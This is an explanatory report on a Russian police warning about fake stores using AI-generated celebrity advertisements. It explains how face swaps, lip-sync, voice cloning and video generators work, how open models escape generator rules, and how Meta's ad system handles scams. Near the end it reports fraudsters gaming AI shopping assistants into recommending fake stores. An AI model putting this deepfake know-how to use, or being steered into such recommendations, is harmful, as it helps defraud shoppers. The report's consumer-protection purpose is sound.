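# Russia's October 2026 warning about fake online stores that advertise with AI-generated celebrity videos

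## What Russia's Interior Ministry warned about in October 2026

On 27 October 2026 the cybercrime department of Russia's Interior Ministry warned shoppers about online stores that advertise electronics and other goods at steep discounts, take full payment in advance and deliver nothing. The department added that the advertisements may show well-known people in AI-generated videos. This kind of fraud doesn't require AI, but AI can put a familiar face in the advertisement, which may help persuade shoppers to trust a store they have never heard of.

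A fake store is a website or social media page that takes orders and payment for goods its operators do not intend to deliver. A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. An AI-generated video of a celebrity recommending a shop they have never dealt with is a standard example, although the passages that Russian journalists quoted from the October warning do not contain the word "deepfake".

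The department's full title is the Department for Organising the Fight against the Unlawful Use of Information and Communication Technologies, which Russian newspapers shorten in different ways. This report calls it the "cyber police" because its own channels use the name Cyber Police of Russia.

### The text of the warning

The cyber police published the warning on their Telegram channel (post 5891) and on their channel on MAX, a Russian messaging app. RIA Novosti's *МВД предупредило о схеме мошенников с использованием ИИ* (2026) gives the fullest account and links to the Telegram post. *МВД* (Bobyleva, 2026), a short item for the state television news site Vesti, credits the MAX channel and quotes the central passage.

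A fake store offers *tekhnika*, a Russian word for both electronics and household appliances, at a large discount. The sellers attribute the low price to "delivery from abroad" or a big sale. They ask for full payment in advance and tell the buyer to expect the order within a month. When the goods don't arrive on time, the sellers claim the order is stuck at customs. The buyer never gets the money back.

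The cyber police mentioned celebrities in only one sentence, writing that fraudsters "may use" AI-generated videos of well-known people to make the advertising more convincing. They did not explain whether the fraudsters make these videos by putting a celebrity's face on someone else's body, fitting new words to the mouth in a real interview or generating the whole clip. Bobyleva's paraphrase mentions the "faces" of well-known people, which slightly suggests face swapping, but the word is the journalist's and so is weak evidence of the method.

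Then comes the advice:

- Study reviews of the store on independent sites.
- Avoid full prepayment. Pay on receipt, or through a service with payment protection, which holds the money back from the seller until the buyer has the goods.
- Ignore pressure and haste. Phrases such as "today only", "two items left" and "the offer ends in an hour" are manipulation.

All of this concerns the purchase. The reports that keep closely to the post contain no tip for recognising a faked video.

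They also omit the names of any celebrities or stores, where the advertisements ran, how many people paid, how much those people lost and whether the police have opened any criminal cases. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the cyber police had received many complaints, had received one, or just had a general sense that fraudsters do this.

### How the outlets reworded it

Vesti published the story at 08:24 and RIA Novosti at 08:38. Prime's *МВД рассказало, как мошенники используют образы звезд для обмана* (2026) followed at 09:36 with almost the same text as RIA Novosti's. Prime is a business news agency inside Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that also owns RIA Novosti. Vesti belongs to VGTRK, the state broadcaster. RT, which the state also funds, published *В МВД предупредили о мошенничестве с использованием образов знаменитостей* (2026) just after noon.

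Two business dailies outside those groups also carried the story, in Kommersant's *В МВД предупредили о мошенничестве с помощью ИИ-роликов со знаменитостями* (2026) and Vedomosti's *МВД предупредило об обмане в ИИ-роликах со знаменитостями* (2026). Their independence from the state groups adds little, because they were reporting the same warning. Kommersant and RT link to the same Telegram post as RIA Novosti. All the reports rest on that one post by one department, though people who search for the story and find many headlines may take them for confirmation.

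News coverage did not consistently keep the word "may" from the post. RIA Novosti keeps it in the first sentence and in the quotation, but writes in its headline that fraudsters "use" AI images of celebrities. The summary on the same page, which RIA Novosti labels as the work of its own AI, also has "use". Bobyleva opens with "use" and includes "may" only in the last line. Vedomosti has "use" in its summary line. Kommersant omits "may" and opens by announcing that a new fraud scheme using AI has appeared in Russia. Of the outlets that reworded the post, RT stayed closest to it on this point.

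Leaving "may" out of the headlines matters somewhat, because the word has two readings, as does the Russian verb. It can mean that some of these stores advertise with fake celebrity videos and others don't, in which case the headlines are fair enough. It can also mean that fraudsters are able to do this and people should be ready for it, in which case the headlines report a possibility as something that has happened. The quoted text doesn't show which meaning the cyber police intended, and without a named case there is no other way to check.

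Other changes are smaller. In RT's version the fraudsters delay the refund by blaming customs, whereas the passage that Vesti quotes says only that the money isn't returned. INFOX.ru's *МВД* (2026) is the version to be careful with. It puts the sentence about celebrities in quotation marks, as the ministry's own words, but the wording differs from what RIA Novosti quotes; somebody seems to have paraphrased the sentence and left the quotation marks on. It then lists nine tips, some of which repeat the ministry's advice, such as reading reviews on other sites and paying on receipt. But RIA Novosti, Kommersant and RT don't mention checking whether the lips match the sound or running a reverse image search, so there is no good reason to credit those two tips to the cyber police.

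### The warnings before and after

The ministry often issues warnings about fraud. Judging by the headlines that Vesti lists beside its report, in the first ten days of October it covered more personalised attacks, a scheme with fake websites and another with "profitable financial products". Several of the ministry's other warnings from around that time deal with the same things as its warning of 27 October.

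Some of the warnings are about fraudsters who use AI to imitate people. RIA Novosti's *В МВД рассказали, как мошенники используют ИИ* (2026) reported the ministry's warning on 10 September that fraudsters generate videos of a victim's family members and managers to win trust. On 14 October the ministry explained how fraudsters can deceive relatives with AI. On 22 October it warned that fraudsters clone a teacher's voice, call a pupil's family about an "urgent problem" and ask for money or for codes from text messages, according to Zakharova (2026) in *Россиян предупредили о мошенниках, подделывающих голоса учителей с помощью ИИ*. The ministry considered the near-perfect likeness of the voice the most dangerous part, and told parents to hang up and call the teacher themselves.

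The warning of 21 October, by contrast, is about paying in advance for online purchases, a risk that does not depend on AI. RT's *МВД предупредило о рисках предоплаты при онлайн-покупках* (2026) reports the ministry's warning that a buyer who prepays has no guarantee of getting either the goods or a refund. Vedomosti's *В МВД предупредили о рисках предоплаты при покупках в интернете* (2026) adds that this applies to partial prepayment too. The ministry called a deal dangerous if the seller wants the advance through an anonymous payment system, in electronic money or by transfer to a private person's card. Its signs of a doubtful store included a low price, no courier or pick-up point, no contact details, and a seller who offers a scan of a passport as proof of identity.

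The warning of 27 October seems to combine these two subjects, with the prepaid order of 21 October and a faked celebrity in place of the relative or teacher. A faked celebrity can work on anyone who sees the advertisement, and recordings of celebrities are easy to find. To fake someone's son, a fraudster has to find out who he is and get a recording of him, and the result is useful against only one family.

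A list of signs of a fake store followed on 31 October. According to Popov (2026) in *В МВД объяснили, как мошенники применяют ИИ для обмана граждан*, the ministry reminded people in mid-November that a voice or picture online no longer guarantees who they are dealing with.

On 21 November, Pyotr Shcherbachenko, an associate professor at the Financial University, a state university in Moscow, gave a warning much like the October one. He told RT that fraudsters were imitating the looks, voices and manner of speech of actors, performers and bloggers to advertise goods that do not exist. Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт предупредил о фальшивой рекламе товаров и инвестиций с участием звезд*, summarises the interview. Shcherbachenko went further than the cyber police by saying that the faked stars also promote dubious investments, that the fraudsters copy the design of real stores and use similar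 web addresses, and that an invitation to finish the order in a messenger is a bad sign. He also stated the use of faked celebrities as a fact, where the cyber police had written "may". The warning still includes no named celebrity or store, so it adds limited evidence.

### Whether the scheme was new

Kommersant called the scheme new. That word does not appear in the passages that RIA Novosti and Vesti quote from the post, and RT does not use it either, so the description appears to be Kommersant's own. The earlier warnings give some reason to doubt that the scheme was new.

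The ministry had warned about deepfakes of public figures more than a year earlier. In July 2025 www1.ru's *Scammers Impersonate Officials with Deepfakes, Calling Victims via Video Link* (2025) reported a ministry warning about fraudsters who set up WhatsApp and Telegram accounts in the names of regional heads and mayors. The fraudsters messaged citizens from these accounts and sometimes made video calls using a deepfake, blaming a "poor connection" for any flaws in the picture. That scheme impersonated officials in calls to individuals, not celebrities in advertisements for discounted phones.

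*Easy money on Wildberries promised* (www1.ru, 2025), from the same month, reports a warning from Wildberries & Russ, the company behind one of Russia's largest online marketplaces. Its security team described fraudsters who used the Wildberries name and the images of entertainers and other media personalities to promise easy earnings in Telegram channels, in closed chats and on websites, and then stole money and personal data. The scheme resembles the one from October 2026 in its use of famous people, but it offered income rather than a cheap washing machine. It also did not necessarily involve AI, since fraudsters can use someone's image with an ordinary photograph.

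Moskva 24's *В МВД сообщили о существовании в интернете более 150 тыс сервисов* (2026) reported in June that the ministry had counted more than 150,000 online services that generate deepfakes, and that fraudsters were using faked voices and videos more often.

The elements of this scheme all existed before October 2026, but none of these earlier warnings describes a faked celebrity advertising goods from a fake store. The ministry may have warned about that combination for the first time on 27 October, but fraudsters could have been running such advertisements long before the cyber police posted about them.

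Russian outlets also use the word "new" freely. Zvezda's *Россиян предупредили о новой схеме мошенничества при помощи ИИ* (2026) had already applied the phrase "new scheme" to the ministry's September warning about AI, and Vesti did the same with the cloned teachers in October. Kommersant then reported the arrival of faked celebrities in advertisements. Almost a month later, on 21 November, Lenta.ru's *Россиян предупредили о новой схеме мошенничества с участием знаменитостей* (2026) announced it again, citing Shcherbachenko's interview, and said that fraudsters had "begun" to make such advertisements.

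Two days later, the cyber police used a different verb, writing that fraudsters "continue" to pose as well-known people and heads of state bodies and may use deepfakes to do it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *МВД* (2026) quotes their 23 November post, which was about fake accounts.

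## How a video of a celebrity is faked

The cyber police did not say which of several possible techniques the advertisements used. A face swap puts the celebrity's face onto the person in another video. Lip-sync changes the mouth in a real video of the celebrity to match new speech, which voice cloning can supply. A video generator can make the whole clip from a picture of the celebrity and instructions. Fraudsters can combine these techniques, and with any of them they also need a voice if the celebrity is to recommend the shop aloud.

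### Face swap

The original deepfake software, which a Reddit user published, had one encoder and two decoders, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020). An encoder is a neural network that reduces a picture of a face to a list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture. For example, the software might be trained on pictures of a celebrity and an actor. The encoder processes both people's pictures, but one decoder rebuilds only the celebrity's and the other only the actor's. The training program compares each rebuilt picture with the original and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. Because both people's pictures pass through the same encoder, its numbers come to describe things every face has, such as an angle and an expression. The celebrity's decoder learns the features that make the celebrity recognizable.

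To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of the actor and gives the numbers to the celebrity's decoder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, express this in a formula, here slightly simplified:

$$x_{s \to t} = D_s(E(x_t))$$

The encoder $E$ processes a frame of the actor, $x_t$, and the celebrity's decoder $D_s$ turns the output into $x_{s \to t}$, the celebrity's face with the actor's expression and angle. The software puts this face back into the frame and repeats the process for every other frame. It learns one pair of faces at a time, so it must be trained again for each new celebrity.

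Newer methods avoid the retraining by using a face recognition network, which turns a face into numbers that stay much the same across photographs of one person but differ between people. *DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one photograph. A video model receives a numerical summary of that photograph, the video to alter and a record of how the head and face move in the video. The model then redraws the face and keeps the background and lighting.

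Recognition networks also measure the likeness. ID similarity is the cosine of the angle between the list of numbers for the faked face and the list for a real picture of the person. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the network detects no resemblance. On 200 pairs of a video and a photograph, many of them difficult, Guo and colleagues' model scored 0.659, while six earlier methods scored between 0.397 and 0.616. Part of that lead may come from the training, which used the same recognition network to give more weight to frames with a poor likeness. But the model also came first when two other recognition networks were used. Nineteen volunteers also rated its likeness highest, at 3.85 out of 5, though the runner-up got 3.78.

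It is hard to say what 0.659 means for somebody watching an advertisement. Li and colleagues also use an easier measure to understand, called ID retrieval, in which software searches all the source pictures for the closest match to each swapped face. Under ordinary conditions, the match was the right person 97% of the time for the best of the 14 methods they tested and less than 16% of the time for the worst, so a face swap does not always produce a good likeness.

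Results usually got worse when the two recordings differed in pose, expression or lighting. One method's result fell from 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues saw distorted mouths, patches of warping and seams at the edge of the face. Guo and colleagues found that the likeness stayed good when the person faced the camera but got considerably worse in profile or during strong movement, although extra training reduced the problem.

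### Lip-sync

A fraudster who has a real interview doesn't need an actor. Lip-sync software takes the interview and a new soundtrack and replaces only the area around the mouth. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSync*, describe the final step for each frame like this:

$$\hat{y} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot G(x, \tilde{x}, A)$$

Here $x$ is the original frame and $\hat{y}$ the altered one. The mask $m$ is a grid with a 1 for every pixel in the mouth area and a 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. $G$ is the network that draws the new face from the original frame, a copy with the mouth blanked out ($\tilde{x}$) and the new audio around that moment ($A$). The formula takes the mouth from the network's output and everything else, including the eyes, the hair and the studio, from the real frame.

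Such a network is hard to train because hardly anybody has recordings of one person saying two different things with identical head movements. Developers usually blank out the mouth in an ordinary video and train the network to restore it from the sound. This works when the sound belongs to the video, but *VidDub* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original mouth is the wrong target when the soundtrack is different. In the last stage of training the paper's main model, 30% of the clips have speech from another clip. For those clips, the training ignores the original mouth and relies on a separate network that scores how well the lips match the sound.

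Developers measure the match with a score called Sync-C, which comes from a network trained to compare mouth movements with sound. In Liu and colleagues' test, real videos scored 8.7 with their own speech and 1.3 with someone else's. VidDub's output scored 10.4 with the original speech and 10.1 with new speech. When a fake outscores real footage, it mostly shows how well training has taught the model to score highly on this kind of test. Liu and colleagues warn that the score does not measure naturalness.

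They therefore also ran lip-reading software on the videos without sound. Its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken, was 17% on real recordings, 50% on VidDub's and above 90% on those from seven other groups' methods. The comparison used only 30 English clips, and on other sets of videos the software made many errors even with the originals, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But the gap suggests that faked lips often move at the right moments without forming the right words. This may matter less in an advertisement than in a laboratory, since few shoppers read lips.

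Likeness scores are also a poor guide to how convincing a fake is, though they can rank methods within one test. Liu's group and Luo's group both tested an earlier method, LatentSync, and measured facial likeness with the same recognition network. LatentSync scored 0.913 in one test and 0.599 in the other, presumably because the videos and the frames they compared were different. People's preferences were also mixed. Fifteen raters who didn't know which method had made which clip preferred VidDub's synchronisation to LatentSync's in 123 of 150 comparisons, but preferred LatentSync on likeness by 100 to 46. Overall, the two methods came out about even.

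Lip-sync needs very little material, since the clip the fraudster wants to alter already shows the celebrity. Its faults appear mostly around the mouth. According to *SyncAnyone* (2025), blanking out the mouth and refilling it commonly causes trouble with turned heads, loss of likeness and visible borders. The tests in *TBDub* (2026) cover side views, rapid head movement, and hands or microphones in front of the face, and check for faults such as flickering lips and fused teeth. In Luo and colleagues' examples, several methods produced no output for some turned or partly covered faces.

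These faults are becoming less common. *UniSync* (2026) reports that its own, newer method succeeded in more than 93% of difficult scenes where existing methods often break down.

### Voice cloning

Voice cloning, the technique in the ministry's warning about teachers, makes the new soundtrack sound like the celebrity. A neural network first turns a recording of the celebrity into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. A speech model then uses the embedding to read a script in a voice that resembles the celebrity's.

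*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the Chinese retailer JD.com. A language model processes the text and plans the speech in 0.08-second pieces, each based on the ones before it. Another network turns each plan into sound, using the speaker embedding and the sound produced so far. The system needs only a few seconds of the person's speech, and the recording can contain moderate background noise. During training, the developers took each embedding from at most ten seconds of audio.

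Researchers test a cloned voice for speaker similarity and word error rate. Speaker similarity is the voice equivalent of ID similarity for faces. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is the cosine between the embeddings that a speaker-verification network produces for the cloned speech and the real recording. Word error rate compares the intended text with a software transcript of the cloned speech. A clone can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because speech can be clear without sounding like the person being imitated.

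Chen and colleagues compare 17 systems on a public test called Seed-TTS. According to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), the test's ordinary part has 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese samples, each with a reference recording and a sentence to speak. On the English samples, speaker similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 and the word error rate from 1.2% to 3.0%. Chen and colleagues' own system had the lowest average error rate, at 2.5%, but six of the 11 other systems with complete results matched the speaker's voice more closely.

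Voice cloning fails most clearly on difficult text. On the hard part of the test, 5.5% to 23.4% of characters were wrong. Chen and colleagues mention long repetitive sentences and tongue twisters as typical problems. A sales pitch for a discounted phone is much easier text. There is less evidence for other languages. In *Confucius4-TTS*, similarity stayed above 0.72 in all 11 languages tested, but each language had only two reference speakers.

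### Generating the whole clip from a picture

Face swaps and lip-sync alter existing footage. A video generator can produce a scene that nobody filmed, such as a celebrity unpacking a washing machine. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into video.

In training, a program takes a real clip, mixes it with noise and has the network work out how to undo the mixing. Many recent models, VidDub among them, use a version called flow matching. The mixture is

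$$x_\sigma = (1 - \sigma)\,z + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - z) \big\|^2$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $z$ is the real clip, in a compressed numerical form.
- $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size as $z$.
- $\sigma$ is the share of noise, from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (nothing but noise), and $x_\sigma$ is the mixture at that share.
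- $c$ is everything the network gets as guidance, for example a text, a soundtrack or a picture of a person.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\epsilon - z$ is the correct answer, the difference between the noise and the clip.
- The double bars with the 2 square the errors and add them up. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many clips, noises and values of $\sigma$.

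The model predicts this difference because subtracting $\sigma(\epsilon - z)$ from the mixture leaves exactly the original clip, $z$. When the model generates a new clip, it starts from pure noise, which doesn't contain any particular clip. Its first prediction is roughly an average over all the clips that would fit the guidance, which would look like a blur. So the model moves only a little way in the predicted direction, predicts again from the slightly less noisy result, and repeats. Liu and colleagues' main model takes 48 such steps. They then trained a faster version to reach nearly the same result in two.

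Guo and colleagues' face-swap model and Chen and colleagues' voice model train on versions of the same objective. They differ mostly in the guidance $c$ and in how much of the original recording they have to keep.

For a celebrity video, the important part of $c$ is the reference picture. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (2026) describes one way to use it. The system compresses the picture into the same kind of numbers as the video and places them beside the noisy video, so that the network can use the face at every step. The network may copy too much, such as the photograph's pose, lighting or background. To prevent that, the developers distort the picture's shape, colours and layout during training, so that only the person's identity is useful to copy.

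A frontal photograph doesn't show a person's profile or how they smile, which *AnyID* (2026) treats as a basic flaw of working from a single picture. The model has to invent the rest, and the result may look like somebody else. A video of the person gives the model more to work with. The system in *Avatar V* (2026) takes one lasting anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes, together with a soundtrack and a description of the scene, and is meant to reproduce the person's manner of talking as well as their face. In its developers' own tests, it beat several leading generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, both on automatic measures and with human judges.

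According to *FaithfulFaces* (2026), both open and commercial systems still have trouble with complex facial movement, and the person's identity becomes distorted. Luo and colleagues explain that a lip-sync model keeps the head movements of a real performance, along with any cuts and covered faces, while a generator has to create all the movement and fit it to the speech.

Voice cloning and video generation are also becoming less separate. Some generators produce picture and sound together, and *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) shows that developers can add a chosen person's voice to such a model with one extra layer. In the paper's test, the model received a single reference clip of the speaker for each sample.

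### Why celebrities are easy targets

Most celebrities appear in many hours of clear public footage, which researchers have relied on for years. Li and colleagues describe Celeb-DF, a collection for testing deepfake detectors that contains more than 5,600 fakes made from 590 YouTube interview videos of 59 people. The people in those interviews mostly face the camera, the view that face swaps and lip-sync handle best. Another collection, FaceForensics++, has 1,000 videos from YouTube, and Li and colleagues noticed that Vladimir Putin appears in two of them and Barack Obama in three.

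Faking a video of someone takes less footage than it used to. The original face-swap software had to learn each face from a set of pictures, whereas current methods can work from one photograph and a few seconds of speech. Many private people have put that much online, so fraudsters can also clone teachers and relatives, as the ministry warned. Fraudsters fake celebrities because strangers recognise them. Celebrities also give them more footage to choose from, since hundreds of interviews are likely to include one with good light and clean sound.

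### Generators' rules on real people

A company that runs a video generator on its own servers receives every request, so it can enforce rules about real people. It can refuse prompts that name a celebrity, check uploaded photographs for faces, inspect the finished clip and close the accounts of people who keep trying. It can also add a provenance mark to the clips it allows. The rules usually make an exception for people who consent. For example, when OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness. Companies revise these rules often, so this example doesn't show what each generator allowed in late 2026.

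Such rules do not restrict a model whose weights anyone can download. The model runs on the user's own computer, so its developer never receives the request and cannot refuse it. The licence may forbid faking real people, but that is unlikely to deter somebody who already plans to take money for goods that don't exist.

Capable models of this kind are common. *FaithfulFaces* lists three open video generators, HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX and Wan, and notes that many research groups build on them. Liu and colleagues built VidDub on Wan, and made much of their training material with H3, a generator that the Chinese company MiniMax released openly in 2026.

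The big video generators' rules also don't address much of the problem, because lip-sync doesn't require a general video generator. Nearly the whole picture is real footage, and the models can be tiny by current standards. The smallest in Liu and colleagues' comparison dates from 2020 and has 36 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, while VidDub has 2.8 billion. Strict rules at every large company would probably make fully generated celebrity clips harder to get, but would do little to stop someone from altering the mouth in a real interview and adding a cloned voice.

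## How the advertisements reach buyers

The operators of a fake store can pay a platform to show a faked video, or spread it for free through messaging apps, channels and social media accounts. The cyber police did not say which of these they meant.

Much of the public evidence about paid scam advertisements concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Late in 2025 Reuters published several articles based on internal Meta documents. Its reporters later won a Pulitzer Prize for their work on the company, and the articles are collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents are good evidence of how a very large advertising system deals with fraud, but because Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, they are only weak evidence of what Russian shoppers see.

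### From the advertiser's account to the viewer

To place most advertisements on Meta's platforms, an advertiser first opens an account by giving an email address or phone number and typing in a name and date of birth. Reuters reported that advertisers whose identity Meta had verified brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the share was 70% by the time of the Reuters article.

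The advertiser uploads the video, adds a link to the store and chooses an audience, for example by country, age and interests. Software checks the advertisement against the platform's rules and estimates how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster.

Whenever there is space for an advertisement on somebody's screen, the advertisers who want to reach that person compete for it in an automatic auction. The highest bid doesn't always win. Meta tells advertisers that it ranks them by "total value", which is roughly

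$$V = b \times p + q$$

Here $b$ is the bid, $p$ is the estimated probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, and $q$ is a score for the advertisement's quality, which falls if many people hide the advertisement. A faked celebrity may therefore help the fraudster win the auction as well as persuade the shopper. If a famous face doubles $p$ and $q$ stays the same, the fraudster can win the same space with half the bid.

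Meta's staff noted that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treats a click as a sign of interest. The people most open to these offers therefore see the most of them.

These advertisements are cheap to run. In late 2024, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is roughly $1.30 per thousand showings, a crude average over many countries and kinds of fraud. At that price, one prepaid order for a $300 phone would pay for more than 200,000 showings.

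### Why review misses so many of them

A platform of Meta's size cannot have people check every advertisement, so software makes most of the decisions, and the company has to choose the probability of fraud at which it acts. Reuters found that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put that probability at 95% or higher. If those estimates are accurate, nine in ten advertisers who score 90% are fraudsters, and Meta's policy was to charge them more and let them keep advertising. A lower threshold would stop more fraudsters, but also more honest shops that look suspicious.

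New accounts are a particular problem because they have no record to judge. According to Reuters, Meta found in 2022 that seven in ten newly active advertisers were promoting fraud, illegal goods or poor-quality products. Stone replied that the company regularly shuts such accounts down, sometimes on the day they appear. But a banned advertiser can sign up again where nobody checks identities.

A store that takes prepayment is also hard to catch because an advertisement with a phone, a low price and a link may break no visible rule. The fraud only becomes clear when the phone fails to arrive, and the stores that the cyber police described tell buyers to wait up to a month. Any complaints would reach the platform after that, when the advertisement may already have ended.

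Meta's policies also fail to cover some scams. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer fashion brand, much like those in the October warning. Staff also found $250,000 of fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta removed those advertisements for other reasons.

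User reports do not make up for this. According to Meta's safety staff, by 2023 Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The reports concerned messages, so the share for advertisements could be higher or lower.

### Matching celebrities' faces

Software can check the celebrity's face in an advertisement before anybody loses money. In October 2024 Meta announced a test of face recognition for this purpose. When its systems flag an advertisement showing a public figure as a possible scam, they compare the face with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the advertisement is a scam, the company blocks it. Meta planned to begin with about 50,000 public figures.

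A more convincing fake should be easier to match to the celebrity it copies, because the comparison relies on the same kind of network that researchers use to score a face swap's likeness. But a match doesn't establish whether the celebrity agreed to appear. Real endorsements match too, so Meta needs other signs of fraud before it blocks an advertisement. Matching also can't help when the celebrity isn't in the system or the presenter isn't a real person.

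There is little evidence of how well face matching works. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Those figures cover every kind of scam and every countermeasure, so face matching's contribution is unknown. Reports can also fall without a fall in scams, because people report only the scams they recognise, and a good deepfake is harder to recognise.

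### What Meta earned from scam advertisements

Reuters reported on 6 November 2025 that Meta had projected internally in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This is often wrongly shortened to "10% from scams", but the figure also includes advertisements for illegal gambling and prohibited products. The $7 billion figure for "higher risk" scam advertisements is more relevant here.

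Reuters also reported that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a consumer brand. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

Meta acted against scams but limited how much revenue it could lose by doing so. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Small advertisers could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked them, while some large ones collected more than 500 strikes. Meta aimed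 to cut the 10.1% share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

Meta's "penalty bids" reflect the same compromise. From 2024, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win an advertising auction, to make their advertisements less profitable and so less common. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so the measure probably did some good. However, it should work least well against fake stores. A real shop that sells a phone for 60,000 roubles at a 5% margin can spend at most 3,000 roubles per sale on advertising without losing money. A fake store that advertises the phone for half that price never has to buy one, so it could spend most of the 30,000 roubles on advertising and still make a profit.

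Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is stronger evidence that enforcement depends on how much revenue the company is willing to lose. About 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content in 2024. The share fell to 9% in the second half of the year while a special team was working to reduce it, though other changes may have contributed. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

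Checking every advertiser's identity would also reduce fraud, as Meta's staff acknowledged. They estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who failed them. In Meta's tests in markets where such checks are compulsory, scam advertisements fell by as much as 29%, but its system showed many of the blocked ones to people in other countries instead. In Taiwan, which made the checks compulsory, the digital ministry reported a 94% fall in advertisements that impersonate someone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ministry counted a narrower category and had also begun scanning advertisements with its own software.

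Stone called the documents "a selective view" and said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. Both objections are reasonable. Somebody chose which documents to leak, and Reuters chose what to publish from them. But Meta said it had later arrived at a lower figure and declined to give it, so the 10.1% estimate is still the best one available.

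By late 2026, Meta faced several lawsuits over scam advertisements. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, argued in July that the US law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts does not give Meta sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Three users who said they had lost money to cryptocurrency advertisements also sued (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). Meta responded to one suit by arguing that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Rhode Island sued in October, alleging that Meta helped to create scam advertisements and profited from them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

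### Routes that cost nothing

Fraudsters can also reach buyers without paying for advertising. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users encountered 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as free classified listings and messages from fake profiles, compared with 15 billion paid ones. Even perfect review of paid advertisements would not stop the organic attempts.

In Russia, links sent through messengers are one way fake stores reach buyers. RT's *Депутат Немкин предупредил о фальшивых магазинах с дешёвыми товарами* (2026) reports that Anton Nemkin, a member of the State Duma's information policy committee, said in August 2026 that fraudsters had begun sending links to fake stores with low prices on a mass scale. His description closely matches the stores in the October warning, including the full prepayment, but does not mention AI or celebrities. Links in private messages never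 pass through advertisement review, and they may come from the account of someone the recipient knows. Reuters describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scam for about a month, despite more than 100 reports to Meta by her estimate. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to her.

Social media accounts can also build an audience with ordinary videos. The British consumer organisation Which? found seven suspicious accounts with presenters who appeared to be AI-generated, on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Its *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes craftspeople with sad stories who asked viewers to support them by buying cardigans, mugs or vases. The videos had hundreds of thousands of views. One account showed a boy selling cardigans, then a man selling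 inflatables with much the same story.

TikTok removed the accounts that Which? reported to it. YouTube labelled some of the videos as AI-generated, and Meta was still investigating when the article came out. YouTube's response seems the least useful to shoppers, since honest businesses also use AI presenters and the label doesn't show whether a shop is real. Seven accounts are far too few to rank the platforms, however. Which? thought these sellers would probably send buyers a poor substitute, while the cyber police described Russian stores that send nothing.

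If sellers use an invented presenter instead of a faked celebrity, nobody can complain that the video used their face without permission. But an invented presenter isn't famous, so the sellers have to rely on the story to persuade buyers.

More recently, fake stores have also reached buyers through AI assistants. Ozon, one of Russia's largest online marketplaces, said in November 2026 that fraudsters were promoting fake stores in ways that led assistants to mistake them for suitable results and recommend them to shoppers. Ganiev (2026), in *Ищете выгодные товары через нейросеть?*, adds that fraudsters use deepfakes of well-known people to advertise sales that don't exist. Ozon sees a lot of online fraud, but it also benefits if shoppers become nervous about buying elsewhere.

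### Earlier advertisements with faked celebrities

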